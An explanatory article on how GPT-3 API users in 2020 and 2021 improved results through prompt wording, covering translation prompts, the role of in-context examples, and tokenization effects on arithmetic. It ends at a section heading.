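# Prompt programming by GPT-3 API users in 2020 and 2021

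## GPT-3, its API and the tests OpenAI published

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts text. The American company OpenAI described it in May 2020 and opened it to selected outside users the next month. Those users reached it through an API (application programming interface), which let their own programs send it text and receive text back. They could not alter the model, but they could choose the text it continued. Getting a model to do a task by choosing that text is called prompt programming.

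Over the next eighteen months, people with access found wordings, number formats, step-by-step framings and kinds of task that OpenAI had either not tested or had got low scores with. Some of these people were researchers, and many were programmers, writers and hobbyists who posted their results on blogs and social media. Judging what they added requires knowing how the model produces text and what OpenAI had already tried.

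### From prompt to completion

GPT-3 is a language model that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. OpenAI trained it on web pages, books and Wikipedia, adjusting its 175 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. To write, the software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the completion.

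GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method that cuts text into these tokens, hides individual letters and digits from the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token. The model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, holds at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 English words at that average. The prompt and completion share this window, so a prompt full of examples leaves less room for an answer. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect on what comes next.

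A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. Near zero, the software picks the more likely token practically every time. A low temperature suits sums and trivia questions, which have one right answer. Most users set it high for poems.

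OpenAI first released GPT-3 as a base model, trained only to predict the next token, with no later training to follow instructions. An instruction in the prompt is therefore more text to continue. A question typed on its own may get an answer or four more questions, since questions in print are often followed by answers but also appear in lists. When Brown and colleagues supplied the first sentence of a supposed news article, GPT-3 often continued it as though it were a tweet, adding replies and follow-up tweets. They fixed this by putting three earlier news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted. Much of users' later prompting took the same approach of arranging the prompt so that the wanted text was the most likely continuation.

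### How OpenAI tested the model

In 2020, language models were usually fine-tuned for a task, which means trained further on thousands of labelled examples of it, changing the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues instead tested how well a single model could do with its parameters unchanged and the task given only in the prompt. They used more than two dozen existing datasets and some tasks of their own, under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without any solved examples. A one-shot prompt contains one solved example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as the context window will hold, typically between 10 and 100.

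For the few-shot condition the procedure ran as follows.

1. For each test question the researchers drew K solved examples at random from the task's training set. They placed these in the prompt, separated by one or two line breaks, and then added the test question without its answer.
2. Larger values of K usually helped but not always. Where a dataset had a separate development set (the labelled part that researchers use for tuning), they tried a few values of K there and ran the best one on the test set.
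3. On multiple-choice tasks they did not ask the model to write anything. They computed how probable the model made each answer option as a continuation of the prompt, and took the most probable option as its answer.
4. On tasks with free answers they generated text by beam search, which carries several partial answers forward at once and keeps the most probable. They kept four, with a correction for length.
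5. They scored free answers by whatever measure was standard for the dataset, such as an exact match or the overlap of words with a reference answer.

Comparing options by probability needs some care, because a long option contains more tokens and each token lowers the total. For most tasks Brown and colleagues therefore compared the probability per token. On three sets of exam-style questions (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE) they got better development-set results with a ratio:

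P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

The denominator is the option's probability after a bare cue with no question in front of it. Dividing by it removes the advantage of phrases that are common anywhere and leaves a measure of how much the question raised the option's probability. An API user who types in a multiple-choice question instead gets a written completion, which may not match the option that scores highest.

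GPT-3's results were strong enough to attract attention well outside the field. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, few-shot GPT-3 scored 71.2%, ahead of models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark suite (a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, used to compare models), it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a well-known earlier model, and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. Brown and colleagues also devised tests whose answers were unlikely to be in the training text, including arithmetic and unscrambling words. In one experiment, about 80 American participants tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones and were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's weak spots included translation without examples, arithmetic on longer numbers and Word in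 Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Users later tried to improve its results on all three.

OpenAI's researchers reworded some benchmark tasks before giving them to GPT-3. For yes-or-no tasks, they replaced the labels 0 and 1 with words such as "True" and "False", which carry some meaning in ordinary text. The clearest example is LAMBADA, a dataset in which the model must guess the last word of a passage and needs the whole passage to do it. In the plain version of the task, nothing indicates that the next word is the last, so the model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Earlier researchers had filtered out such words. Brown and colleagues instead rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with a blank at the end followed by an arrow and the answer. In one example, a sentence about Alice visiting her friend ended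 in a blank, and the arrow pointed to "Bob".

With several examples in that fill-in-the-blank format, GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, compared with 76.2% zero-shot and 68.0% for the best earlier system. With only one example, it scored 72.5%, lower than with none. The format did not help every model, and the smallest in the GPT-3 family lost almost 20 points in the few-shot version. The zero-shot test used the plain passage, so the ten-point gain combines the effect of the blank with the effect of the examples. Part of LAMBADA was also in GPT-3's training text, though the researchers' own check found that this had a negligible effect on the score.

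So the published paper already contains the kind of technique that users became known for. Brown and colleagues routinely tuned the number of examples, but they describe changing the format itself only for particular tasks. They also wrote that zero-shot testing is in some cases "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what the tester wants without seeing an example. A request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for instance, doesn't specify the columns. They still thought one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, testing was the fairest comparison with human performance. OpenAI's researchers had thus acknowledged in print, before any outsider could try the model, that a bad zero-shot result could come from a missing ability or from an unclear request.

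### What API users could see and change

OpenAI (2020) announced a private beta of the API on 11 June. It described the API as a "text in, text out" interface to models from the GPT-3 family and invited applicants to "help us explore the strengths and limits of this technology". Early partners included the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, the first two months were free and OpenAI admitted only customers it judged qualified.

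Access grew slowly. A press report from July 2020, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, described OpenAI "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. By 22 September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). A separate programme for academics also had a long queue, and that September OpenAI was admitting very few researchers and giving priority to work on fairness and representation. Anyone who wanted to release a product to the public also had to pass a review, in which OpenAI treated open-ended uses as riskier than narrow ones. People were still waiting for access in mid-2021, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list only that November. The early findings therefore came from a selected group of users who had applied early, had a plausible project or had a following.

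Most API users worked in the Playground, a web page with a text box, a set of ready-made prompts and a column of settings. A user typed a prompt, pressed a button and saw the completion appear underneath, and could then edit the prompt or the completion and continue. Besides temperature, the settings included top-p, which excluded the least likely tokens before the software picked one. Other settings penalized repetition, because GPT-3, like its predecessors, tended to get stuck in loops.

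Two further features helped users find out what the model could do. The first displayed token probabilities, so a user could see that a wrong answer had been only slightly more probable than the right one, or find the exact word where a completion went wrong. A user could also tell that the examples in a prompt were not helping if the two possible answers to a yes-or-no problem stayed near 50% each, however many examples the prompt contained.

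The API's "best of" setting generated several completions independently and returned the one to which the model gave the highest probability. On a question with one right answer, this could make up for an unlucky random sample. It helped less with fiction and verse, where the most probable of twenty completions was often repetitive or a famous poem from the training text. The ranking used only the model's probabilities and did not check whether an answer was true, and twenty completions cost twenty times as much as one. "Best of" also differed from the beam search in OpenAI's tests, which the API did not offer, so a user who copied a free-answer prompt from the paper word for word was still not repeating the paper's experiment.

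OpenAI advertised fine-tuning, or training on a customer's own examples, in its announcement, but ordinary beta users could not yet do it in mid-June 2020. If GPT-3 failed at something, they could change only the prompt and the settings, which partly explains why they put so much ingenuity into prompts.

### AI Dungeon as a way in

People without API access could use GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by the company Latitude in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude had early access to GPT-3, and in the summer of 2020 it released a version of the game built on it, called the Dragon model. This version cost $10 a month, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), and had a week's free trial. Players could also start a game from their own prompt, and many asked GPT-3 questions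 instead of playing the adventure.

On 2 August 2020 Nick Walton, the creator of AI Dungeon, wrote on Twitter that the game was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" (nickwalton00, 2020). The first piece of text after any custom prompt came from GPT-2, OpenAI's much smaller model of 2019, which Latitude used there to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. Everything after that came from a GPT-3 model that Latitude had fine-tuned on text adventures. The game also blocked certain tokens, trimmed unfinished sentences and passed on only about the last 1,000 tokens of context, half of what the API allowed. One person replied to Walton that they had been seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the API itself.

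These differences could make GPT-3 look either worse or better in AI Dungeon than it did through the API. A wrong answer might have come from GPT-2, or from a model that training had pushed towards melodrama, and players had no "best of" setting for retrying properly. Good storytelling might owe something to the fine-tuning. Latitude also kept changing the system, and players reported a steep fall in quality in March 2021. Results from the game are best kept separate from results from the API, and a 2020 report is fairly weak evidence on a close question if its author doesn't say which one they used.

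### The end of the original models

In the API, the four original base models were named ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest, and davinci corresponded to the paper's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI announced in July 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that it would retire all four models, and its *Deprecations* page gives the shutdown date as 4 January 2024. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, copies that customers had set up before 6 July 2023 stayed available until 14 June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*.

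OpenAI said that, from the shutdown date, programs that requested davinci by name would automatically receive a newer base model, davinci-002. Someone who reran a 2020 test script unchanged in the spring of 2024 could therefore have got plausible numbers from a different model. OpenAI later scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and by November of that year the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements.

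Even while davinci was running, users could not be sure of reproducing a result exactly, because OpenAI said in its original announcement that it was "constantly upgrading" the technology behind the API. OpenAI never released the model's parameters. Outsiders who doubt a finding from 2020 or 2021 can try the same prompt on another base model to test whether the technique carries over, but they have to rely on the completions, screenshots and test logs that users saved at the time to learn what GPT-3 itself did.

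## Translation prompts without examples, and what examples do

GPT-3 translated badly without examples. When Brown and colleagues tested the full 175-billion-parameter model on French-to-English translation, it scored 21.2 with no examples, 33.7 with one example translation and 39.2 with 64. The best system trained specifically for the task scored 35.0. People commonly took these figures to mean that GPT-3 learned to translate from the examples in its prompt.

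Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued instead, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, that GPT-3 could already translate French and that OpenAI's zero-shot prompt had failed to show this. They had access to the API and drew on prompting tricks that its users and AI Dungeon players had shared. To support their argument, they wrote two prompts without examples and compared them with OpenAI's.

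### The prompts and the scoring

OpenAI used a question when the prompt had no examples and an equals sign when it had at least one. In the prompts below, square brackets mark where real sentences go.

OpenAI, no examples:

```
Q: What is the English translation of [French sentence] A:
```

OpenAI, one or more examples:

```
[French example] = [English translation]
[French sentence] =
```

Reynolds and McDonell's "simple colon" prompt:

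```
French: [French sentence]
English:
```

Their "master translator" prompt:

```
A French phrase is provided: [French sentence]
The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
```

The colon prompt contains no instruction. It looks like an entry in a phrasebook, where almost nothing but an English version could come next. To add examples, Reynolds and McDonell put finished pairs above it in the same layout. The master translator prompt describes the task, in wording that a careful translation fits better than a clumsy one. This is a mild form of a technique that users relied on for fiction, which was to have GPT-3 write in someone else's voice.

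Both teams measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a machine's translation with a human translator's version, called the reference. The calculation finds what proportion of the words in the output also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are those four proportions, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has r, B equals 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

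Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Friday" and the output leaves out "new". All seven words of the output match, as do five of the six pairs, three of the five triples and one of the four runs of four. The fourth root of the product is about 0.59 and the brevity penalty is about 0.87, which gives a BLEU score of about 52. Most readers would accept this translation. BLEU is a poor guide to any single sentence, so researchers pool the counts over a whole test set before combining them. Output still in French matches almost nothing apart from names and numbers.

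Reynolds and McDonell took their sentences from WMT'14, a French–English dataset from a 2014 workshop on machine translation. They used Babbage and Curie, the two middle-sized models in the API, and reran OpenAI's prompts on both so that they could compare all the prompts on the same models.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
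| OpenAI format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's ten-example format by 5.4 points, and the master translator prompt did nearly as well. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored 1.6 points below OpenAI's ten-example format, and only the master translator prompt beat that format.

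### How good the comparison is

OpenAI's published scores were higher than most of these. Its 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 15.5 with no examples, 31.6 with one and 36.4 with 64. Its 13-billion-parameter model scored 22.4, 31.4 and 38.3, respectively. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the models in its API, so Reynolds and McDonell assumed that Babbage was the 6.7-billion-parameter model and Curie the 13-billion-parameter one.

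Both models were probably smaller than that. The research group EleutherAI ran the API models on four of the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper and looked for the closest match among OpenAI's published scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a story or a set of instructions, Curie got 68.5%, compared with 67.4% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 70.9% for the 13-billion one. Babbage got 54.5%, close to the 1.3-billion model's 54.7%. EleutherAI considered the matches suggestive but not proof. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes a list from OpenAI that pairs Curie with a 6.7-billion-parameter model and Babbage with one of about a billion.

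Curie's scores should therefore be compared with OpenAI's figures for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, but the two sets differ in an odd way. With no examples, the rerun scored slightly higher than OpenAI had reported (18.7 against 15.5). With one example it scored much lower (24.1 against 31.6), and even with ten it stayed below OpenAI's one-example score. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that OpenAI had changed the API or used unpublished settings. The API's lack of beam search may also have contributed. If so, it also affected the new prompts, and the comparison is fair. If the difference came from how OpenAI formatted its examples, the new prompts outperformed a poor reproduction of OpenAI's method.

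The colon prompt scored 33.3 on Curie, a little above OpenAI's published one-example score and about three points below its published 64-example score. Reynolds and McDonell could not run 64 examples themselves because of API limits. Their result supports the claim that a good zero-shot prompt can match a handful of examples, but not that it can match 64.

The most useful comparison in the table is between the colon prompt with no examples and the same prompt with ten. Both prompts were run on the same model with the same layout and API, so the uncertain baseline doesn't matter. Ten examples added 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage.

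The experiment was also small. Reynolds and McDonell, who cited limits on budget and time, tested one language pair in one direction. They did not run davinci, the model that had made GPT-3 famous. They gave no margins of error, so the 0.4-point difference between their two prompts on Curie means little. They also wrote that similar format changes improved most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, especially those for question answering, but they gave no scores. For their seed phrases for splitting a problem into steps, they gave sample completions but no scores.

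### Ruling out unwanted continuations

Reynolds and McDonell examined the models' responses to OpenAI's zero-shot prompt and found that the failed ones often contained no attempt at translation. The model had instead continued with another sentence in French, or produced blanks and underscores like those on a worksheet for students to fill in.

A fairly modest number of such failures could account for the low scores. If a fraction f of the outputs match nothing in the reference and are about as long as real translations, each of the four proportions in BLEU is multiplied by 1 − f, and so is the score. Curie's score would drop from 33.3 with the colon prompt to 18.7 with OpenAI's question if 44% of its answers to the question were not translations and the rest were as good as its answers to the colon prompt. This calculation is rough because Reynolds and McDonell did not report how many such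 failures there were. They recommended reporting benchmark scores both with and without these failures. They also predicted, but did not test, that leaving them out would bring GPT-3's zero-shot and 64-example scores close together.

The model fails in this way because of what it learned to predict. A person who receives a request to translate usually knows who is asking and what they want. GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways that *any* writer might have continued the text, including writers of language textbooks and worksheets. In symbols, with d standing for the kind of document that the prompt might come from:

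P(translation | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(translation | d, prompt)

The sum runs over every kind of document that fits the prompt, so a prompt can fit the wanted document perfectly and still do badly if it also fits many others. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that a good prompt has to be consistent with the wanted continuation and *inconsistent* with the unwanted ones.

They worked through an example that starts from an ordinary request:

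```
Translate French to English: Mon corps est un transformateur de soi ...
```

The model's most common failure here is to add another French sentence. This is a reasonable prediction, since a textbook exercise may well have a passage of several sentences under that heading. Users can tighten the request in stages.

1. A line break after the French sentence makes an English sentence more likely to come next. But some passages run over several lines, so more French is still possible.
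2. Changing the opening to "Translate this French sentence to English" makes a longer passage less likely, because the heading now refers to a single sentence.
3. Quotation marks around the French show where it begins and ends. A French passage can contain quotations of its own, however, for instance in a dialogue, so the next line could still be French.
4. The colon prompt puts the label "English:" after the French sentence. Hardly any document has French text directly after that label.

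These changes only reduce the number of documents in which something other than a translation would come next. They contain no information about how to translate. OpenAI's researchers had done much the same on LAMBADA when they added a blank to show that the passage needed exactly one more word.

Examples can also make a translation the likely continuation. After ten French sentences, each followed by its English translation, it would be strange for an eleventh to be followed by anything else. A single pair makes the pattern less clear, and Reynolds and McDonell found that it could make translations worse. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered the score by 5.5 points on Babbage and 5.7 on Curie. In the completions, they saw signs that the model had treated the example as the start of a continuing story, so that its content leaked into the translation of an unrelated sentence. They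 called this semantic contamination.

In OpenAI's format, by contrast, one example raised the score by more than five points on both models. The two results could both be explained if an example clarifies the task but also introduces subject matter that may have nothing to do with the next sentence. The clarification helps when the prompt leaves the task unclear, but the colon prompt was already clear and so had little to gain. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Reynolds and McDonell did not count the contaminated outputs. As a remedy, they suggested using many examples or adding text that presents the examples as separate exercises.

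### Locating a task or learning it

Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the translation results that examples in a prompt often help GPT-3 find a task it learned in training, rather than teach it a new one. They called this task location. It is hard to dispute for translation, because ten sentence pairs contain very little of the vocabulary and grammar of French. Nearly everything the model needs must already be in its parameters.

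Task location also predicts how scores should change as the number of examples grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially gives a 5% probability to the text being a list of translations, and that each example is ten times as likely to appear in such a list as in other text. One example raises the probability to about 34%, a second to 84% and a third to 98%, which leaves little for further examples to add. If examples only locate a task, they should help a lot at first and then hardly at all, and a prompt that already makes the task clear should get most of the benefit without them.

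Some of the best evidence for this view is in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes of model on translation from Romanian into English. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 3.2 zero-shot and 26.3 with a single example, which could not have taught it Romanian. The zero-shot scores also did not rise steadily with size. The 2.7-billion model got 16.3 and the 6.7-billion model only 8.3, although the larger one was better once it had an example (33.2 against 30.6). OpenAI's question probably happened to make the larger model less likely to start translating, since it is unlikely that it knew less Romanian. As in the French tests, adding the first example also changed the prompt from a question to an equals sign, so part of the gain comes from the new format.

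Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's ability to translate "clearly must be learned during pretraining". They described a spectrum from recognizing a familiar task to learning a new skill from scratch, and thought different tasks might fall at different points on it. They thought GPT-3 might truly learn artificial tasks that its training text was unlikely to contain, and they had built five of these from scrambled words. Each used the 10,000 most common words of 5 to 14 letters. The few-shot prompts contained 100 examples, and the scores below are percentages of words that GPT-3 recovered exactly.

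| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
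| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With examples, the model's score rose from almost nothing to 67.2% on the first task, and by less on the next three. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". It could hardly do them without examples, and they doubted that such puzzles were common in its training text, though they could not be certain.

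Their zero-shot prompt weakens the argument somewhat. It asked GPT-3 to unscramble the letters into a word in all five tasks, but in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" the letters are already in order, and only the extra punctuation and spaces need removing. The 8.3% may therefore reflect a misleading request as well as a missing skill, much as the low French score did. More than half of the total gain came with the first example. A fairer test would have described each task accurately.

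The gains after the first example are harder to explain away. On the rotation task the score rose from 21.7% with one example to 37.9% with 100, and on the harder anagrams from 8.6% to 15.1%. That is slow progress if the model only had to identify a simple task, though perhaps it was still narrowing down the kind of scrambling. However, 100 examples had practically no effect on reversing words, where the rule is as easy to state as any of the others, and this counts against a strong claim of learning. All five tasks are also unusually hard for a model that reads tokens instead of letters, so they are not well suited to testing for learning in general.

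A prompt can contain information that is new to the model. In another test, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and had it use each in a sentence. Given the definition of a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about an uncle's gift that the narrator loves to play at home. GPT-3 could already use the names of instruments in sentences, but it could have got the meaning of "Gigamuru" only from the prompt.

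### Tests with random and invented labels

If GPT-3 learns a task from its examples, examples with wrong answers should keep it from learning the task, but if the examples only show which task is wanted, wrong answers of the right kind should work nearly as well as correct ones.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this test on 26 datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. They used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, including the base version of davinci. They used each model to score answers in two ways, by the probability of the answer given the question and by the probability of the question given the answer, and counted the combinations as 12 models. The prompts normally contained 16 examples. In one condition the examples had their correct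 answers. In another, the researchers replaced every answer with one drawn at random from the possible answers, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

Giving the examples random answers lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random answers still usually did much better than prompts with no examples. Davinci was tested on only six datasets because of the cost, but the pattern was the same.

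When answers are picked at random from two possible labels, about half of the examples are still correct, and a model could in principle learn something from the majority. Min and colleagues therefore also ran some of the models with only wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit it got from correct examples. On classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

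They then changed other parts of the examples to find out what did matter.

- Replacing the questions or texts in the examples with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the combinations they tried.
- Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the researchers scored the answer given the question. It made little difference when they scored the question given the answer, since the model then did not have to produce a label.
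- Removing the pairing, by listing only texts or only labels, did about as badly as giving no examples, or worse.

So the examples in these tests mostly showed what sort of text to expect, what the possible answers were and how to lay them out. Scores also stopped rising much after about eight examples, as expected if the model only has to identify the task. Min and colleagues said their findings fit Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location. They also linked the findings to a theory by Xie and colleagues, in which the examples are evidence about which concept from training applies.

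Min and colleagues read Reynolds and McDonell as saying that examples are unnecessary, and replied that examples are the clearest and easiest way to specify a task. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Reynolds and McDonell also recommended examples for tasks with an unusual format, or where a description would be harder to follow than a demonstration. They objected to treating a low zero-shot score as a measure of what the model can do.

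The random-label result has exceptions. Min and colleagues reported a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial phrases, and noted that Kim and colleagues had since found large losses on classification after reversing the labels. Min's group also expected correct answers to matter more on artificial tasks, which Frieda Rong had examined in 2021 on the Stanford AI Lab blog. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) suggests that the result also depends on how similar the examples are to the test item. Random labels did little harm in its six-example prompts when none of the examples resembled the test item. Its explanation is that a similar example with a wrong label would have influenced the answer more.

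These results show that a model can often manage without correct answers, but not that it is unable to learn from them. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested for learning separately by adding a condition in which recognizing the task would not be enough. They replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with numbers, removed all description of the task, and reassigned the numbers for every prompt, so 0 might stand for a good review in one prompt and a bad one in the next. Nothing in the training text could settle which was which, so the model could answer correctly only by working it out from the examples.

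Their experiments covered 16 classification datasets and the original ada, babbage, curie and davinci models, along with Meta's LLaMA and OPT models. With random labels, where only recognition could help, even small models scored well above guessing. Ada beat the random baseline by about 10 points with eight examples. But these scores stayed roughly flat as the models got larger or the prompts got longer. With the arbitrary numbers, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved steadily as examples were added. With 16 examples, davinci matched its performance with ordinary labels and correct answers.

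This is the strongest evidence that the full-sized GPT-3 could learn something from a prompt, and it comes from the same base models that API users had. But it learned fairly little. Davinci could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and only had to learn which number stood for each. On harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the gains from size were smaller. Pan and colleagues also acknowledged that the model might be matching the examples to patterns from its training, in which case even this would be an advanced form of recognizing a task.

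Their findings make the choice of models in the translation experiment matter more than it seemed to in early 2021. Reynolds and McDonell used Babbage and Curie, which were smaller than they believed, and small models learned less from examples than davinci did. On davinci, ten examples might have added more to the colon prompt's score than the 0.1 points they added on Curie.

Results from a later GPT-3 model also suggest that examples can improve a translation the model would have attempted anyway. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) describes Moslem and colleagues' tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model translated well without examples, but adding more of them still clearly raised its scores for languages common in training text. Examples helped less for the one tested language with little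 text available.

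## Rewriting numbers and letters to suit the tokenizer

GPT-3 could add small numbers well but struggled with large ones. API users discovered that it did much better on large numbers written with commas. The commas changed where the software split a number into tokens, and so changed the form in which the model received the digits. They didn't make the task clearer, as the labels in the colon prompt had done for translation. Users tried similar spelling changes on anagrams, acrostics and verse, with mixed results.

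### How byte-pair encoding cuts a number

GPT-3 uses a list of about 50,000 tokens produced by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters, joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. The software splits new text into tokens by making the same joins in the same order.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the only joins between digits are these:

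1. 1 and 2 become 12.
2. 4 and 5 become 45.
3. 3 and 4 become 34.
4. 6 and 12 become 612.

The numbers 34512 and 34612 differ in one digit, but the software cuts them in different places:

```
34512  →  3 | 45 | 12        34,512  →  34 | , | 5 | 12
34612  →  34 | 612           34,612  →  34 | , | 612
```

In 34512, the second join includes the 4, which leaves the 3 on its own. In 34612, the 4 can still join the 3. A comma never joins with a digit, so adding one splits both numbers at the same place.

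The tokenizer's actual splits are just as erratic. In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist listed how the GPT-2 tokenizer, whose design GPT-3 kept, splits every number from 0 to 9999. Numbers with one or two digits are single tokens. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are single tokens and the rest are split in two, with 485 becoming 48 and 5 but 495 becoming 4 and 95. Of the four-digit numbers, 2.0% are one token, 95.7% are two and 2.4% are three. For example, 2500 is one token, but 3500 is split into 35 and 00, and 4500 into 4 and 500.

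A child adding 3500 and 4500 on paper lines up the thousands, the hundreds and so on. GPT-3 receives 3500 as the tokens 35 and 00, and 4500 as 4 and 500, so no token in one number covers the same columns as a token in the other. The answer, 8000, is a single token. A token's value also depends on what follows it, since 35 means thirty-five hundreds in 3500 but thirty-five units by itself. The model has to learn all this from its training text, where any particular sum becomes rarer as the numbers get longer.

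A comma makes the cuts between tokens more regular, because the tokens before it always represent thousands and the tokens after it always make up a number below a thousand. The cuts inside each group can still vary, as in the invented example. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, mapped which of the 1,000 strings from 000 to 999 have their own token in GPT-3's tokenizer. They found that nearly all multiples of 10 do, but found no clear structure in the rest.

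### OpenAI's arithmetic scores

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each kind, with the numbers in plain digits. In the few-shot condition, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, 25.5% of four-digit additions, and 9 to 10% of five-digit additions and subtractions. On four-digit addition, it scored 4.0% with no examples in the prompt and 14.0% with one.

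GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. When the model got an answer wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which the researchers took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation.

The steep drop in accuracy between three and four digits is roughly what irregular tokens would produce, because nearly half of all three-digit numbers are single tokens and hardly any four-digit numbers are. However, longer sums also have more columns and carries, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The tokenizer splits the numbers in addition and subtraction questions the same way, but GPT-3 got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, 14 points more than for addition, so something else must also have affected the scores.

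### Commas, dollar signs and number words

In the best-measured test by an API user, Matt Brockman ran thousands of sums of widely varying size through GPT-3 and found that writing the numbers with commas improved its accuracy several-fold. Putting dollar signs in front of the numbers improved it further.

In a later article, *1+1=3. Wait, no, 1+1=2*, Brockman reported that the large GPT-3 model was "over 90%" accurate when numbers were written with commas. The article is about four-digit sums, for which OpenAI had reported 25.5%, so the two figures are consistent with a three- or fourfold gain. But Brockman did not describe the test behind the 90% or give a matching score without commas. The prompts and settings probably also differed from OpenAI's, which may explain some of the gap.

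The same article fully describes a test of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 100 four-digit sums written without commas. GPT-J scored 16% at best. The gap between that score and GPT-3's 90% can't be attributed to the commas, because GPT-J is a much smaller model. Brockman left the test with commas as an exercise for the reader.

Other reports are more anecdotal. One user had GPT-3 do a sum inside a dialogue modelled on Alan Turing's imagined conversation with a machine. The model failed badly at first but often got the sum exactly right with commas in the numbers and a low temperature. The low temperature would have helped anyway, so the commas may explain only part of the improvement.

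Nicholas Hickam, who posted on OpenAI's user forum as DutytoDevelop, gave GPT-3 simple algebra problems in which it had to substitute values for letters. It struggled once the numbers went much beyond two digits. When he rewrote the problems in ordinary language and spelled out the numbers, the model handled large numbers and made fewer mistakes. The evidence is a few screenshots, and because the rewriting also turned the equations into word problems, spelling out the numbers may not have caused the improvement.

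Writing numbers as words could plausibly help, because "three thousand five hundred" states the place value of each digit. People also write numbers this way in a lot of ordinary prose, which makes it harder to attribute all these results to the tokenizer.

### Regular tokens or familiar writing

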